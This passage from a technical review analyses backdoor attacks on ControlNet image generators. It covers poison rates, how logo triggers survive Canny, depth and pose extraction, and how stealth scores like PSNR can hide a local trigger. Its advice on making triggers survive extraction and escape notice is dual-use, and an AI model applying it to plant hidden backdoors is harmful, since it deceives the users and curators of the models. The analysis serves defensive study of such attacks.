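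Neither collection of photographs is clearly easier to attack. At a poison rate of 1%, the attack succeeded much less often on portraits than on ImageNet with Stable Diffusion 1.5 (64% against 91%), but somewhat more often with Stable Diffusion 2 (98% against 90%). The Stable Diffusion 1.5 result is surprising, because portraits look much more alike than ImageNet's animals, vehicles and household objects, which should make the logo easier to pick out among their edges.

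### Ten poisoned examples

One percent of 1,000 training images is only ten, but Lapid and Dubin trained for up to 100 passes through the data. All ten images have the same logo and the same target, so a network could train on that pairing up to 1,000 times.

Every training set had the same size, so the experiments can't show whether the attack's success depends on the share of poisoned examples or their number. Suppose a victim collects 100,000 images from the web. An attacker would need to plant about 1,000 poisoned examples to reach 1% if the share matters, but ten (0.01%) might be enough if the number matters. Lapid and Dubin could test this by keeping the same ten poisoned examples and adding clean images until the training set reached 10,000.

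The cat experiment by Pan and colleagues used a larger training set, but also different triggers and a different target, so comparing the two studies can't settle the question. The question is unimportant for an attacker who publishes a finished ControlNet.

### Why more poison did not always help

Raising the poison rate from 1% to 5% increased the ASR in five of the six edge settings. Raising it again to 10% increased the ASR in three, reduced it in two and left it unchanged in one. The oddest result was for portraits on Stable Diffusion 2, where the ASR fell from 98% to 74% and then rose to 92%.

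The choice of test images cannot explain the larger changes in ASR. On ImageNet with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the ASR fell from 100% to 89% with more poison. If both models were tested on the same 100 images, the attack worked on 11 of them only in the model with less poison. If the two models were equally susceptible, the chance of all 11 differences going the same way would be $2 \times 0.5^{11}$, or about one in a thousand. The drop from 98% to 74% is about five times its standard error.

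Chance variation between training runs is a much more plausible explanation. Lapid and Dubin give only one result for each setting. If repeated runs had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 14 points, so a drop of 24 points would be unusual but not remarkable. Three or more runs per setting would show whether the pattern is real.

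The models also trained for different lengths of time, because training stopped when a model scored perfectly on 50 validation images. A model with a true ASR of 74% would pass that check about 3 times in 10 million, so the 74% model almost certainly trained for all 100 passes. A model with an ASR near 100% probably stopped much sooner. Two figures in the same row of the table may therefore reflect differences in training length as well as poison rate.

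Papernotes attributes the drops at 10% to overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training examples instead of learning the general pattern. Some memorization is likely with 1,000 images and up to 100 passes. But overfitting should be a bigger danger at a poison rate of 1%, because a network can memorize ten edge maps one by one. With 100 poisoned maps from unrelated photographs, the logo is the main thing they have in common, so learning to recognize it is easier than memorizing each map. Overfitting at 10% also doesn't explain why the ASR for portraits on Stable Diffusion 2 fell at 5% and recovered at 10%. A simple test would compare the ASR on triggered maps from the training set with the ASR on new ones. An overfitted backdoor would have a high ASR only on the training maps.

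The scoring rule could also contribute. If a higher poison rate produced images that were still explicit but less like the reference, the ASR would fall even though the content was no safer. Separate pass rates for the content and similarity tests would show whether this happened.

### Stable Diffusion XL

At a poison rate of 1%, the backdoor in Stable Diffusion XL rarely worked, with an attack success rate of 8% on ImageNet and 11% on portraits. Papernotes describes the model as more robust at low poison rates and notes that Lapid and Dubin don't analyse the reason in depth. It mentions one possible cause, the model's refiner, which is a second network that improves the image at the end.

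A simpler explanation is that the larger model needed more poisoned examples. On portraits, the ASR rose from 11% with about ten poisoned examples to 100% with about 50. On ImageNet it rose more slowly, to 61% and then 78%. An attacker who trains the ControlNet can easily use 50 poisoned examples instead of ten, so the low figures should give little reassurance to someone who downloads an add-on for Stable Diffusion XL. They would matter more for a victim who trains on poisoned data from the web, where the attacker may control only a tiny share.

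The low rates might also come from weak training in general. If a ControlNet for Stable Diffusion XL learned little from 1,000 images, it would follow neither the logo nor ordinary edges very well. Lapid and Dubin could check this by measuring how closely the same models follow clean edge maps. A model that follows clean edges accurately but does not respond to the logo would be much better evidence of resistance to the backdoor.

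### Pose maps

A pose map usually shows a body as coloured lines and dots on a black background. According to Papernotes, Lapid and Dubin's revision includes one experiment with pose maps. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and MPII, a collection of photographs of people in everyday activities. They blended the trigger, the silhouette of a figure lying down, into the map.

| Poison rate | ASR | 95% interval for 100 test images |
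|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 71–87% |
| 5% | 99% | 95–100% |
| 10% | 74% | 65–82% |

Results for ImageNet edges with the same base model also peaked at 5% and then fell. The fall from 99% to 74% is too large to come from the test images alone, but the same doubts about single training runs apply.

The experiment is evidence that a ControlNet can learn a backdoor from pose maps as well as edge maps. It is less informative about how subtle the trigger can be, because a pose map normally contains only thin lines and dots, which makes a filled silhouette easy for a network to recognize. The silhouette is also placed directly in the map, so the figures do not apply when a user feeds a photograph into a pose estimator.

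All three results use one base model, one trigger and one collection of photographs. Pan and colleagues did no experiment with pose maps.

### One trigger instead of three

Pan and colleagues repeated their edge and depth experiments with a trigger in only the prompt or only the control map. The two success rates were 76.1% and 64.2% for edges, and 16.2% and 15.5% for depth. The map's trigger alone therefore worked at least 64% of the time with edges and at most about 16% with depth.

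Suppose that the triggers act separately, with success rates $a$ and $b$, and that either one is enough. If they succeed independently of each other, the rate for both together is

$$1-(1-a)(1-b)$$

| Experiment | Single-trigger rates | Expected for both, if independent | Measured with all triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel art, edges | 76.1% and 64.2% | 91.4% | 97.6% |
| Cat faces, depth | 16.2% and 15.5% | 29.2% | 96.9% |

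In the pixel art experiment, the combined rate is only a little higher than two independent triggers would produce, but in the cat experiment it is more than three times what they would produce. The model may have learned to respond mainly when "kitty" and a marked depth map occur together. This is plausible because the poisoned examples contained all the triggers at once, so training did not require the network to respond to each one alone.

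The combined tests also include a third trigger, in the input image, which might account for most of the successes with cats. Pan and colleagues do not report how well it works alone. Of the eight possible combinations of triggers being present or absent, they report three for edges and depth (all triggers, prompt only and map only) and one for masks (all triggers).

One of the missing combinations is the input with no trigger, which would give the error attack rate (EAR). It matters most for the cats, where the two single-trigger rates differ by 0.7 percentage points, less than half the standard error of the difference if each rate comes from 1,000 tests. Two weak triggers could have such similar rates, but so could two triggers that don't work, if the classifier mistakes about 16% of the generated cats for dogs. An EAR near 16% would suggest that neither trigger works, while an EAR near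 zero would mean that each has a small effect.

If "kitty" does have an effect alone, ordinary users could discover the backdoor by accident. Someone who types "kitty" with a clean depth map would get a dog about 16% of the time, and the chance of at least one dog in ten attempts would be above 80%. Users are unlikely to type the misspelled "pixlated image" by accident. The third phrase, "picture", is extremely common in prompts, so that backdoor stays hidden only if the word has little effect without the other triggers.

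The gap between the edge and depth results may have nothing to do with the kind of map. The tasks differed, since adding a small bee to a picture is not the same as replacing a cat with a dog, and so did the strength of the triggers. By LPIPS, the change to the edge map was about three times as large as the change to the depth map (0.097 against 0.033), and the misspelled phrase was further in meaning from the original prompt than "kitty" was. The edge experiment's triggers were therefore more conspicuous, which makes it easier for a network to learn to detect them separately.

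### The altered text encoder

Pan and colleagues also retrain the text encoder, the part of Stable Diffusion that converts a prompt into numbers. They write that retraining is meant to bring the trigger phrase "a kitty" close in meaning to "a dog", but their equation brings it close to the original phrase, "a cat".

The two descriptions imply different roles for the control map. If the encoder treats "a kitty" as "a dog", the prompt already specifies a dog before ControlNet contributes anything. In that case, the low success of each trigger alone would suggest that a clean depth map of a cat usually outweighs the prompt. If the encoder treats "a kitty" as "a cat", ControlNet has to learn from the poisoned examples to produce a dog instead.

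In both cases, the combined success rates apply to a complete package that includes the altered text encoder. Someone who adds only the ControlNet to their own copy of Stable Diffusion would keep the original encoder, and the backdoor might work less often. Pan and colleagues compare the altered encoder with one they trained without protecting the original phrase, but they do so to measure how far the meaning of ordinary words drifts. An ASR measured with the original encoder would be more useful to such a user.

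Lapid and Dubin change only the ControlNet, so their results apply directly to a poisoned add-on.

### Masks

The highest combined rate, 99.1%, comes from the mask experiment, which Pan and colleagues added in the December 2024 version of the paper. The July version covers only edges and depth, with the same success rates for both.

The target is one fixed picture of a hat, which is probably easier to learn than a different dog for each cat. With 1,000 tests, the difference between 99.1% and the cats' 96.9% is too large to be chance, but it may not be due to the type of map, because the trigger phrase, the photographs and the strength of the triggers also changed.

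No test used the mask's trigger alone, so that trigger could account for nearly all of the 99.1% or none of it. The simplest way to find out would be to test the same backdoored model without the mask's trigger, keeping the other two.

### Conditioning scale and denoising steps

A ControlNet user can change settings that affect a backdoor without knowing it exists. Lapid and Dubin varied the conditioning scale and the number of denoising steps, as well as the strength of the trigger. They reported average detector scores from 0 to 1, not attack success rates.

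The average score sets limits on how many outputs can pass the content test. If $m$ is the average and $q$ is the share of outputs that score above the threshold of 0.7, then

$$\frac{m-0.7}{0.3}\;\le\; q\;\le\;\frac{m}{0.7}$$

An average of 0.95 means at least 83% of the outputs pass the content test, while an average of 0.65 is consistent with anywhere between 0 and 93% of them passing. The ASR is at most $q$.

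As the conditioning scale increased, the average score stayed low at first, then rose steeply and levelled off. Above a scale of 0.5, it was close to 1 for ImageNet on both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2, and for portraits on Stable Diffusion 1.5. For portraits on Stable Diffusion 2, it rose more slowly and reached only about 0.65 at full scale.

The rise is probably steep because each generation step builds on the result of the one before. At a low scale, ControlNet has too little influence to stop the base model from steering the noisy picture towards an ordinary scene. At a higher scale, the early steps leave traces of the target in the noisy picture, which the base model then treats as part of the picture and helps to complete.

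A user could therefore suppress the backdoor by keeping the conditioning scale below about 0.4, but this would also weaken the edge map's control over the image. Lapid and Dubin measured only the explicit-content score in this test. To judge whether a low scale is a practical precaution, they would also need to measure how well the outputs follow clean edges at each setting.

Lapid and Dubin varied the number of denoising steps from 10 to 100 and found that it made little difference. On ImageNet the average score stayed above 0.9 for both base models, with small fluctuations around 50 steps. For portraits it was roughly 0.95 to 1.0 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and between 0.5 and 0.7 on Stable Diffusion 2, with no clear trend on either model.

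This result is unsurprising because the target is fixed. At each step the network estimates the finished picture, and a well-trained backdoor gives the same estimate whenever the logo is present. Ten large steps therefore produce the same picture as 100 small ones. A backdoor with varied targets might be more sensitive to the number of steps, because the network would have to form a new picture during sampling.

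Lapid and Dubin describe portraits on Stable Diffusion 2 as the most resistant setting. This is hard to reconcile with their main table, where the same combination has the highest ASR of any edge model at a 1% poison rate. That ASR, 98%, requires an average detector score of at least 0.69, slightly above the 0.65 in the conditioning-scale test. The 74% ASR at a 5% poison rate requires only 0.52. The conditioning-scale test therefore probably used the 5% model, and the resistance may be specific to that one trained model rather than to Stable Diffusion 2 or portraits in general.

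### Quality of ordinary outputs

A backdoor is of little use to an attacker if the ControlNet produces noticeably worse pictures from clean maps. The last column of this table recalls the increases in FID that Pan and colleagues found. The other columns give their measurements of how much the triggers change the inputs, with LPIPS for images and CLIP similarity for prompts:

| Experiment | LPIPS, input image | LPIPS, control map | Prompt similarity | Relative increase in FID |
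|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel art, edges | 0.804 | 0.097 | 0.682 | 0.469 |
| Cat faces, depth | 0.024 | 0.033 | 0.941 | 0.047 |
| Everyday photographs, mask | 0.102 | 0.099 | 0.972 | 0.254 |

Only the cat model comes close to preserving the original quality. The cat experiment also has the weakest triggers in its images and control maps, but this may be a coincidence, because the three experiments differ in many other ways.

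A backdoor could raise the FID on pixel art this much in at least two ways. The training may have made all the outputs slightly worse, or the bee may sometimes appear without a trigger. The second explanation is worth checking because the phrase or the marked edge map alone is usually enough to produce the bee. Counting bees in the outputs from clean inputs would distinguish between the two explanations.

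The LPIPS of 0.804 for the pixel art input image is also strange. It is about 15 times the value Chen and colleagues found for StegaStamp watermarks in photographs, and would normally mean that the marked image looks very different from the original. Both versions of the paper give the same number. If it is correct, the claim that the triggers are stealthy doesn't hold for that input image.

Pan and colleagues write that their attack produces significantly better outputs and stealthier triggers than existing attacks. Their comparison with three earlier attacks lists only which inputs each can use as a trigger. They didn't run the other attacks on the same images, so they have no measured difference to support the claim.

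Lapid and Dubin measure ordinary outputs with SSIM, LPIPS, PSNR and CLIP similarity. Their July table does not include an unpoisoned ControlNet for comparison, so a drop in quality that affected all the backdoored models equally would go unnoticed.

PSNR and SSIM are also poor measures for this purpose if they compare an output with the photograph its edge map came from. A ControlNet that works correctly may still turn a red car blue, so both scores would be low for a clean model too, and these harmless differences could hide a moderate loss of quality. A better test would give the backdoored model and an equally trained clean one the same clean maps, prompts and starting noise, and measure how accurately each follows the edges.

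### Evidence for each kind of map

For edge maps, both studies found that a trigger in the map can work without a trigger phrase in the prompt. Lapid and Dubin's results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2 are the most useful, because they cover two collections of photographs and were obtained without changing the base model. The only evidence for pose maps is one experiment, known from Papernotes, that put the trigger directly in the map. For depth maps, a trigger in the map alone worked poorly in the only test. For masks, nobody has published a test of a trigger in the mask alone.

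Lapid and Dubin write that automatically generated edge or depth maps let an attacker make ControlNet produce arbitrary content. Their experiments do not include depth maps, and each successful output reproduces the same explicit picture.

We can't use these results to rank the four kinds of map by vulnerability, because the studies changed the photographs, the trigger and often the target along with the map. A fair comparison would compute edges, depth, pose and masks from the same set of photographs. It would train each ControlNet several times, using the same target, poison rate and training length, and triggers that are equally easy to see.

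No independent replication of either study appears to have been published. Pan and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers could start with the trigger combinations missing from the paper. According to Papernotes, Lapid and Dubin withhold their poisoned models and triggers for safety reasons and provide only sanitized scripts. Another team would have to make its own logo and choose its own target picture, but the results would at least show whether the high success rates depend on the originals.

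## What happens to a trigger when a photograph becomes an edge, depth or pose map

Lapid and Dubin put their logo in a photograph, but their backdoor can respond only to the parts of the logo that the extractor preserves in the control map. An edge detector can turn a faint outline into a bright white line. A depth estimator should leave out a flat printed pattern, and a pose estimator keeps little more than the positions of a person's joints. A trigger that is hard to see in the photograph may therefore be obvious in the map, or missing from it.

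### How Canny edge detection works

The Canny detector, a common source of edge maps for ControlNet, finds places where brightness changes abruptly. It often begins with a slight blur to remove specks of noise. It then estimates how steeply the brightness changes at each pixel, usually with a Sobel filter, which multiplies the 3-by-3 block around the pixel by fixed weights and adds up the results. For changes from left to right and from top to bottom, the weights are

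$$S_x=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-2&0&2\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad S_y=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-2&-1\\0&0&0\\1&2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

A common version of the detector combines the two sums, $G_x$ and $G_y$, into a gradient of $|G_x|+|G_y|$, and another uses $\sqrt{G_x^2+G_y^2}$. Both formulas give the same value for vertical and horizontal edges.

The detector then thins the edges by keeping a pixel only if neither of its two neighbours in the direction of the steepest change has a larger gradient. This reduces a wide band of high gradients to a line about one pixel wide.

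Finally, the detector applies two thresholds. Pixels with a gradient above the upper threshold become white. Pixels between the thresholds become white only if they connect to one of these, directly or through other pixels above the lower threshold. All other pixels become black. This rule allows a line to continue through a weak stretch without filling the map with isolated specks.

The finished map shows where the edges are but not how strong they were. With an upper threshold of 200, gradients of 240 and 800 produce the same white line.

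### From a faint outline to a white line

Suppose a logo at full strength is 200 grey levels brighter than the plain wall behind it, and the thresholds are 100 and 200. At a trigger strength of 0.3, the difference is 60 levels. If the wall has a brightness of 100, a row of pixels across the logo's vertical edge has the values 100, 100, 100, 160, 160 and 160. For the third and fourth pixels, the Sobel filter gives

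$$G_x=(1+2+1)\times(160-100)=240$$

Both pixels are above the upper threshold. Thinning keeps one of them in each row, so the edge becomes a continuous white line. At a strength of 0.1, the difference is 20 levels, which gives a gradient of 80. This is below the lower threshold, so no line appears.

| Trigger strength | Step in the photograph | Gradient | Result in the edge map |
|---|---|---|---|
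| 0.1 | 20 levels | 80 | No line |
| 0.2 | 40 levels | 160 | A line only where it connects to a stronger edge |
| 0.3 | 60 levels | 240 | Full white line |
| 0.5 | 100 levels | 400 | Full white line |
| 1.0 | 200 levels | 800 | Full white line |

In general, a straight vertical or horizontal edge with a full-strength contrast of $C$ has a gradient of $4sC$ at strength $s$. With an upper threshold $T$, it produces a full line if

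$$s>\frac{T}{4C}$$

In this example, the line appears at strengths above 0.25. Increasing the strength further makes the logo more visible in the photograph but doesn't change it in the map.

A step of 60 levels is nearly a quarter of the range from black to white. It would be easy to see on a plain wall, although leaves or patterned fabric could hide it. If the logo's ink covers 5% of the picture, the PSNR is about 25.6 decibels, which is worse than the 28.4 decibels that Chen and colleagues measured for RoSteALS, the most visible of their three watermarks by PSNR. In the edge map, the same outline has a contrast of 255 levels, more than four times that in the photograph.

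A slight blur can remove the line. Suppose the program first replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself (half) and its two horizontal neighbours (a quarter each). The gradient at a strength of 0.3 then falls from 240 to 180, and the line remains only where it connects to a stronger edge. A full line now requires a strength above 0.33.

Very subtle patterns usually disappear. If a trigger changes each pixel by no more than 5 levels, it can change the gradient by at most 60, which is too little to produce a line in a plain area. The trigger can still add or remove parts of lines where the photograph's gradient is close to a threshold, for example by raising the gradient from 170 to 230. These changes would differ from one photograph to the next, so they would be much harder for a network to learn than the outline of a logo.

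Some ControlNets use a neural edge detector instead of Canny. It shades each pixel grey according to how likely it is to lie on an object's boundary. Without a hard threshold, a faint outline may leave a faint line. The result depends on the detector's training, so the calculation for Canny doesn't apply.

### Different thresholds for different users

Zhang and colleagues used random Canny thresholds to make 3 million training examples for their edge-guided ControlNet, and software for running ControlNet commonly lets users adjust the thresholds. The same photograph can therefore produce one edge map with a trigger logo and another without it.

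The logo in the example produces a full line at strengths above 0.125 when the upper threshold is 100, and above 0.5 when it is 400. Raising the threshold to get a cleaner drawing might therefore remove a trigger without the user knowing it was there, and lowering it to capture fine detail might make a trigger work that would otherwise have failed.

Random thresholds could also interfere with poisoned training data. Suppose an attacker plants photographs with a faint logo and the victim computes the edge maps. Some maps will lack the logo but still be paired with the attacker's target, which teaches the network to produce the target from ordinary edge maps. The attack success rate (ASR) may fall, and the error attack rate (EAR) may rise because the target appears without the trigger. This is less of a problem for an attacker who distributes a finished ControlNet, since they make the training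 maps themselves and can check that the logo is in them.

### The trigger-strength experiment

Lapid and Dubin tested how the strength of the logo affects their backdoor on ImageNet and celebrity portraits, each with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2. As in their tests of conditioning scale and denoising steps, they measured the average score from an explicit-content detector, not the attack success rate (ASR).

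On ImageNet with both base models, and on portraits with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the score rose quickly and then levelled off. According to Papernotes, the plateau starts at a strength of about 0.4. On portraits with Stable Diffusion 2, the score reached only about 0.7.

The strength in this experiment refers to the logo in the photograph, before edge detection. Lapid and Dubin show ImageNet pictures at strengths from 0.1 to 0.5, each above its edge map. They describe the logo in the photograph as almost imperceptible up to 0.3 and progressively more visible beyond about 0.5. They write that the pattern "remains clearly preserved" in the edge maps even at low strengths.

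Both descriptions rely on these example pictures, in which circles magnify the area around the logo. Magnification makes it easier to check that the logo is in the edge map, but a user would normally see the map without it. Lapid and Dubin also don't report how much of the outline survives at each strength. It would take tests with people to find out whether ordinary viewers would miss the logo in the photograph.

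Even if the descriptions are accurate, the experiment doesn't establish that an almost imperceptible logo works as well as a visible one, because the logo is almost imperceptible up to a strength of 0.3 and the plateau starts at about 0.4. The score at 0.3 may already be high, but the most useful evidence would be the ASR at that strength and the results of a visibility test on the same photographs.

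Lapid and Dubin call this setting both "strength" and "amplitude", so it isn't clear which of the two formulas they applied. If strength means opacity, the step at the logo's edge is $s\,|k-x|$, where $k$ is the logo's brightness and $x$ the background's. A white logo then has a strong outline on a dark jacket but almost none on a bright sky. If strength means amplitude, the step is $s\,k$ on any background, unless the resulting brightness would exceed the limit of 255. A sky with a brightness of 230 leaves only 25 levels, so the gradient at a straight edge can't exceed 100. A white logo would be hard to detect against that sky under either formula.

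### How much the thresholds can explain

The Canny thresholds probably help explain why the detector score levels off. Once the whole outline is white, a stronger logo doesn't change the map, so ControlNet receives the same input. This explanation is an inference from how the detector works, and Lapid and Dubin didn't test it.

The thresholds should make the score jump suddenly for a single photograph, but the average over many photographs can still rise gradually because the logo's contrast varies with the background. With an upper threshold of 200 and no blur, a logo with a contrast of 250 levels needs a strength of 0.2, one with a contrast of 125 needs 0.4, and one with a contrast of 50 needs full strength. A plateau at 0.4 would therefore suggest that the contrast was usually high, that the thresholds were lower than in this example, or that ControlNet could recognize the logo from part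 of its outline.

If the logo was already clear in the edge map at a strength of 0.1, the score's continued rise above that strength is harder to explain. The map at 0.1 may have contained only fragments of the outline, which a person could recognize in a magnified picture but which might not be enough for ControlNet to respond reliably. The example pictures may also have had backgrounds that made the logo unusually clear.

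Neither the caption to these pictures nor Papernotes' list of training settings includes the Canny thresholds. With a 3-by-3 Sobel filter and thresholds of 100 and 200, no logo at a strength of 0.1 could produce a line on a plain background. Even a pure white logo on pure black would make a step of only 25.5 levels. The gradient is at most six times that, or 153, at a diagonal edge, and a line needs 200 to start. For the logo to be clear at 0.1, the thresholds must have been lower, the detector must have worked differently, or edges already in the photographs must have helped.

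Lower thresholds would let a fainter logo survive in the map, but the extra lines could also make it harder to notice. If steps of 20 grey levels are enough to draw a line, fabric, grass, skin and shadows will produce many lines of their own.

For portraits, the score was close to 1 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but only about 0.7 on Stable Diffusion 2. The thresholds can't explain this gap, because the extractor runs before the image generator, so the same photographs with the same logo and thresholds produce the same edge maps for both base models. The difference must come from the trained networks or from how they generate images.

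Researchers could test the role of the thresholds without training another model. Let $O$ be the pixels that form the logo's outline in the map at full strength, and let $E_s$ be the white pixels in the map at strength $s$. The share of the outline that survives is

$$R(s)=\frac{|O\cap E_s|}{|O|}$$

If the thresholds explain the plateau, the detector score should rise with $R(s)$ and stop rising when $R(s)$ reaches 1. If the score keeps rising after that, something else must be affecting it. The calculation should leave out pixels that were already white without the logo, because in a busy photograph many of them would coincide with the outline by chance.

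### Depth maps and flat patterns

A depth map shows distance in shades of grey, usually with nearer surfaces brighter. When only one photograph is available, a neural network estimates these distances. It learns from photographs whose depths are known from laser scanners, pairs of cameras or computer-generated scenes. A single photograph doesn't determine the distances, since a toy car nearby and a real car far away can look the same. The network therefore relies on clues such as perspective, the position of objects on the ground, shadows, and which objects hide parts of others.

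Flat patterns often create misleading edges. A poster may have strong contrasts, but all of it is at nearly the same distance as the wall. If the network predicts a step in depth at every printed line, the training loss rises because its predictions do not match the measured depths. Many training methods also penalize these false steps directly by comparing depth differences between neighbouring pixels. A well-trained estimator should therefore learn to ignore most print, including a logo in the corner of a photograph.

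Estimators make mistakes, however. A large poster of a street may get some of the depth of a real street, and a logo with realistic shading may look like a raised object. The effect on the map depends on the distance. Suppose a scene extends from 1 to 4 metres, and the map shows inverse distance, $1/d$, on a scale from 0 to 255. If the estimator places a logo 10 centimetres in front of a wall that is 4 metres away, the change in grey level is

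$$255\times\frac{1/3.9-1/4}{1/1-1/4}\approx 2.2$$

Few people would see a 10-centimetre depth error that changes the map by two grey levels. If the estimator makes the same error on a surface 1.1 metres away, the change is about 31 levels, which could appear as a clear bump.

Such errors would be a reliable trigger only if the same logo caused a similar error in many different photographs. An attacker might try to compute a pattern that exploits one estimator's weaknesses, but the pattern could fail if the user chose another estimator. Even a successful pattern might change the estimated depth over a wide area without reproducing its own shape in the map.

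Pan and colleagues added the trigger directly to the depth map, so it did not have to survive depth estimation. Testing whether it can survive would require computing the map from a photograph that contains the trigger, as Lapid and Dubin did for edges.

An attacker who marks the map directly can use a much fainter trigger in a depth map than in a Canny map. Each pixel in a Canny map is either black or white, so any change shifts it by 255 levels. A depth map has many shades, so an attacker can shift a pixel by just a few levels. *Rethink Sparse Signals for Pose-guided Text-to-image Generation* (Xuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes depth maps as dense signals and pose skeletons as sparse ones. In a dense map, almost every pixel carries information about the scene, which leaves room for a faint pattern.

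Pan and colleagues' depth trigger was the subtlest of their three map triggers as measured by LPIPS, but LPIPS relies on networks and human judgements developed for ordinary photographs. Depth maps are grey images with little texture, so a trigger with the same LPIPS score may be more or less visible in a depth map than in a photograph. A small, sharp-edged shape on a smooth surface would look suspicious if the photograph had no object there.

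### Pose maps and detected joints

A pose estimator such as OpenPose discards almost everything in the photograph. It calculates how likely each kind of joint is to be at each position in the picture, then selects the most likely positions and connects them into bodies. If no position is likely enough, the joint is left out. A drawing program then renders the joints as a skeleton.

A typical pose skeleton has 18 points, including the eyes, ears and nose, so 36 coordinates determine the drawing of one person. A 512 by 512 pixel colour photograph contains 786,432 values. Some versions add points for the hands and face, but a small set of coordinates still determines the drawing. Clothing, background and a logo on the wall can affect the map only if they change which points the estimator finds or where it places them.

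A logo could change a pose map by covering an elbow, so that part of the arm disappears from the skeleton. But elbows also go missing in ordinary photographs, whenever an arm is behind someone's back or outside the frame. A backdoor that responded to a missing elbow would often produce its target by accident. A printed picture of a person would be a more distinctive trigger, because the pose estimator might draw a second skeleton. Its lines and dots would look normal, but an attentive user might wonder why the map contained an extra person.

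Papernotes describes the lying silhouette in Lapid and Dubin's pose experiment as a fixed picture with a transparency channel, blended into the pose map, so it apparently never went through an extractor. The summary gives OpenPose as an example of an extractor that a trigger has to survive, but this experiment doesn't test whether a trigger can.

If Lapid and Dubin had put the same silhouette in the photograph, OpenPose might have found no person in the plain dark shape, and the silhouette would then have left no trace in the map. If OpenPose had found a person, the map would have shown a skeleton lying down instead of a filled figure. A ControlNet trained to respond to the filled figure might not respond to the skeleton.

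The silhouette is also difficult to hide in a pose map. On a black background, a silhouette with brightness $k$ and opacity $a$ has a blended brightness of $ak$, so a white silhouette at an opacity of 0.3 has a brightness of about 77 out of 255. Texture might hide a change of that size in a photograph, but most of a pose map has no texture. Someone familiar with pose maps would see a shape that the usual drawing program can't produce, though someone downloading a ready-made pose for the first time might take it for part of the format.

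### The same pattern in three maps

The table compares four things that might appear in a photograph. The edge column uses the Canny thresholds of 100 and 200 from the earlier example.

| In the photograph | Edge map | Depth map | Pose map |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pattern that changes each pixel by at most 5 levels | No new lines in plain areas | Probably no visible change | Probably no change |
| A logo whose outline has a step of 60 levels | Bright white outline | Probably little or no change | No change unless it covers a joint |
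| A printed picture of a person | Outline of the figure | Mostly flat, perhaps with a slight bump | Possibly an extra skeleton |
| A real mug on a table | Outline of the mug | Shape of the mug | No change unless it hides a joint |

Lapid and Dubin's experiments directly support only the result for the logo in an edge map. The other entries are inferences from how the extractors normally work, and a pattern designed to fool a particular depth or pose estimator could be an exception.

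Real objects deserve more testing as triggers than they have received in these experiments. A mug or a traffic cone looks normal in a photograph, and both its outline and its shape can survive extraction, so an attacker could use one as a trigger without making it faint. But ordinary users also photograph mugs and traffic cones, so the object would have to be unusual enough to keep the EAR low.

Whether anyone notices a trigger also depends on which image they look at. A designer who previews an edge map before generating a picture might see a complete logo in the lower right corner, even if it was barely visible in the photograph. Comparing the two images would make the logo more suspicious. A company that generates thousands of pictures automatically may never display the maps, so even a bright white logo could go unseen.

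## Whether a person would notice the trigger

Papers on backdoors often call a trigger "imperceptible" without saying who would fail to notice it. The word can mean that someone comparing the altered image with the original side by side sees no difference, that a viewer who has never seen the original notices nothing odd, or that a reviewer who knows what kind of trigger to look for still can't find it.

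A trigger can meet one of these standards and fail another. If an attacker edits a traffic cone into a street photograph, anyone who compares the two versions will see the cone, but someone who sees only the edited version won't find it unusual. Someone who quickly compares two versions of an image may miss a faint logo in a corner, but a reviewer who knows which corner to check may find it easily.

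Similarity scores such as PSNR and LPIPS compare the altered image with the original, so they are direct evidence only about whether a person would notice the trigger when viewing the two side by side. They can't show whether a cone looks natural in a street or whether a trained reviewer would find a logo.

### Who looks at which image

Users mostly see photographs. A user who took the photograph could compare it with the original file on their camera, but someone who downloaded it from a stock-photo site would see only the altered version.

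The operator of an image service might look at the control maps that customers submit. The operator has no originals to compare them with, but has probably seen many normal maps. If the customer is the attacker, the operator may be the only person they have to hide the trigger from.

A curator who checks training data sees both images in each pair. Lapid and Dubin's poisoned pairs combine the edge map of a portrait or an everyday object with an unrelated explicit picture, so a curator could throw out a pair without noticing the logo. If ten of 1,000 pairs were poisoned, someone who opened 100 at random would see at least one poisoned pair about 65% of the time.

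Lapid and Dubin define stealth as poisoning a tiny fraction of the data while leaving the usual training and validation metrics unchanged. A poisoned pair can satisfy that definition and still look absurd to anyone who opens it. This doesn't matter if the attacker trains the ControlNet and publishes only the finished model, because the people who download it never see the training pairs.

### A faint patch in numbers

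Suppose a patch covers 10% of a photograph and differs from the background by 100 grey levels at full strength. At a trigger strength of 0.3, every pixel in the patch changes by 30 levels, and the rest of the photograph stays the same. The mean squared error is 900 inside the patch and 90 over the whole image, which gives

$$\text{PSNR}_{\text{patch}}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{900}\approx 18.6\text{ dB},\qquad \text{PSNR}_{\text{image}}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{90}\approx 28.6\text{ dB}$$

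The whole-image figure is close to the figure for the RoSteALS watermark, which spreads its changes across the photograph instead of concentrating them in a patch.

If a trigger patch covers a share $a$ of the image, the PSNR of the whole image is higher than that of the patch by $10\log_{10}(1/a)$. The difference is 10 decibels if the patch covers a tenth of the image and 20 if it covers a hundredth. An attacker could therefore raise the PSNR by placing the same patch in a larger photograph, without making the patch fainter.

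SSIM has the same weakness because it averages the similarity of many small windows. If a tenth of the windows are in the patch and have an average similarity of 0.3, and the rest are identical to the original, the score is $0.9\times 1+0.1\times 0.3=0.93$. LPIPS also averages over positions in the image, so a large unchanged area can dilute a local mark's effect on the score.

Researchers could report the score inside the patch as well as the score for the whole image. They could also measure how unevenly the damage is spread, for example with gradient magnitude similarity deviation (GMSD), which *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) uses to choose which images to poison. At each point, GMSD measures how similar the original and altered images are in how sharply their brightness changes. It then takes the standard deviation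 of these similarities. If the similarity is 0.3 in a tenth of the image and 1 everywhere else, GMSD is $0.7\sqrt{0.1\times 0.9}=0.21$, compared with zero for identical images.

A low score on one measure does not guarantee a low score on another. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) compares ten attacks on image classifiers, using measures of the input images, the network's internal responses to them, and its weights. Measures could give conflicting results even within one of these groups, and no attack was stealthy in all three.

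### Scores on line drawings and skeletons

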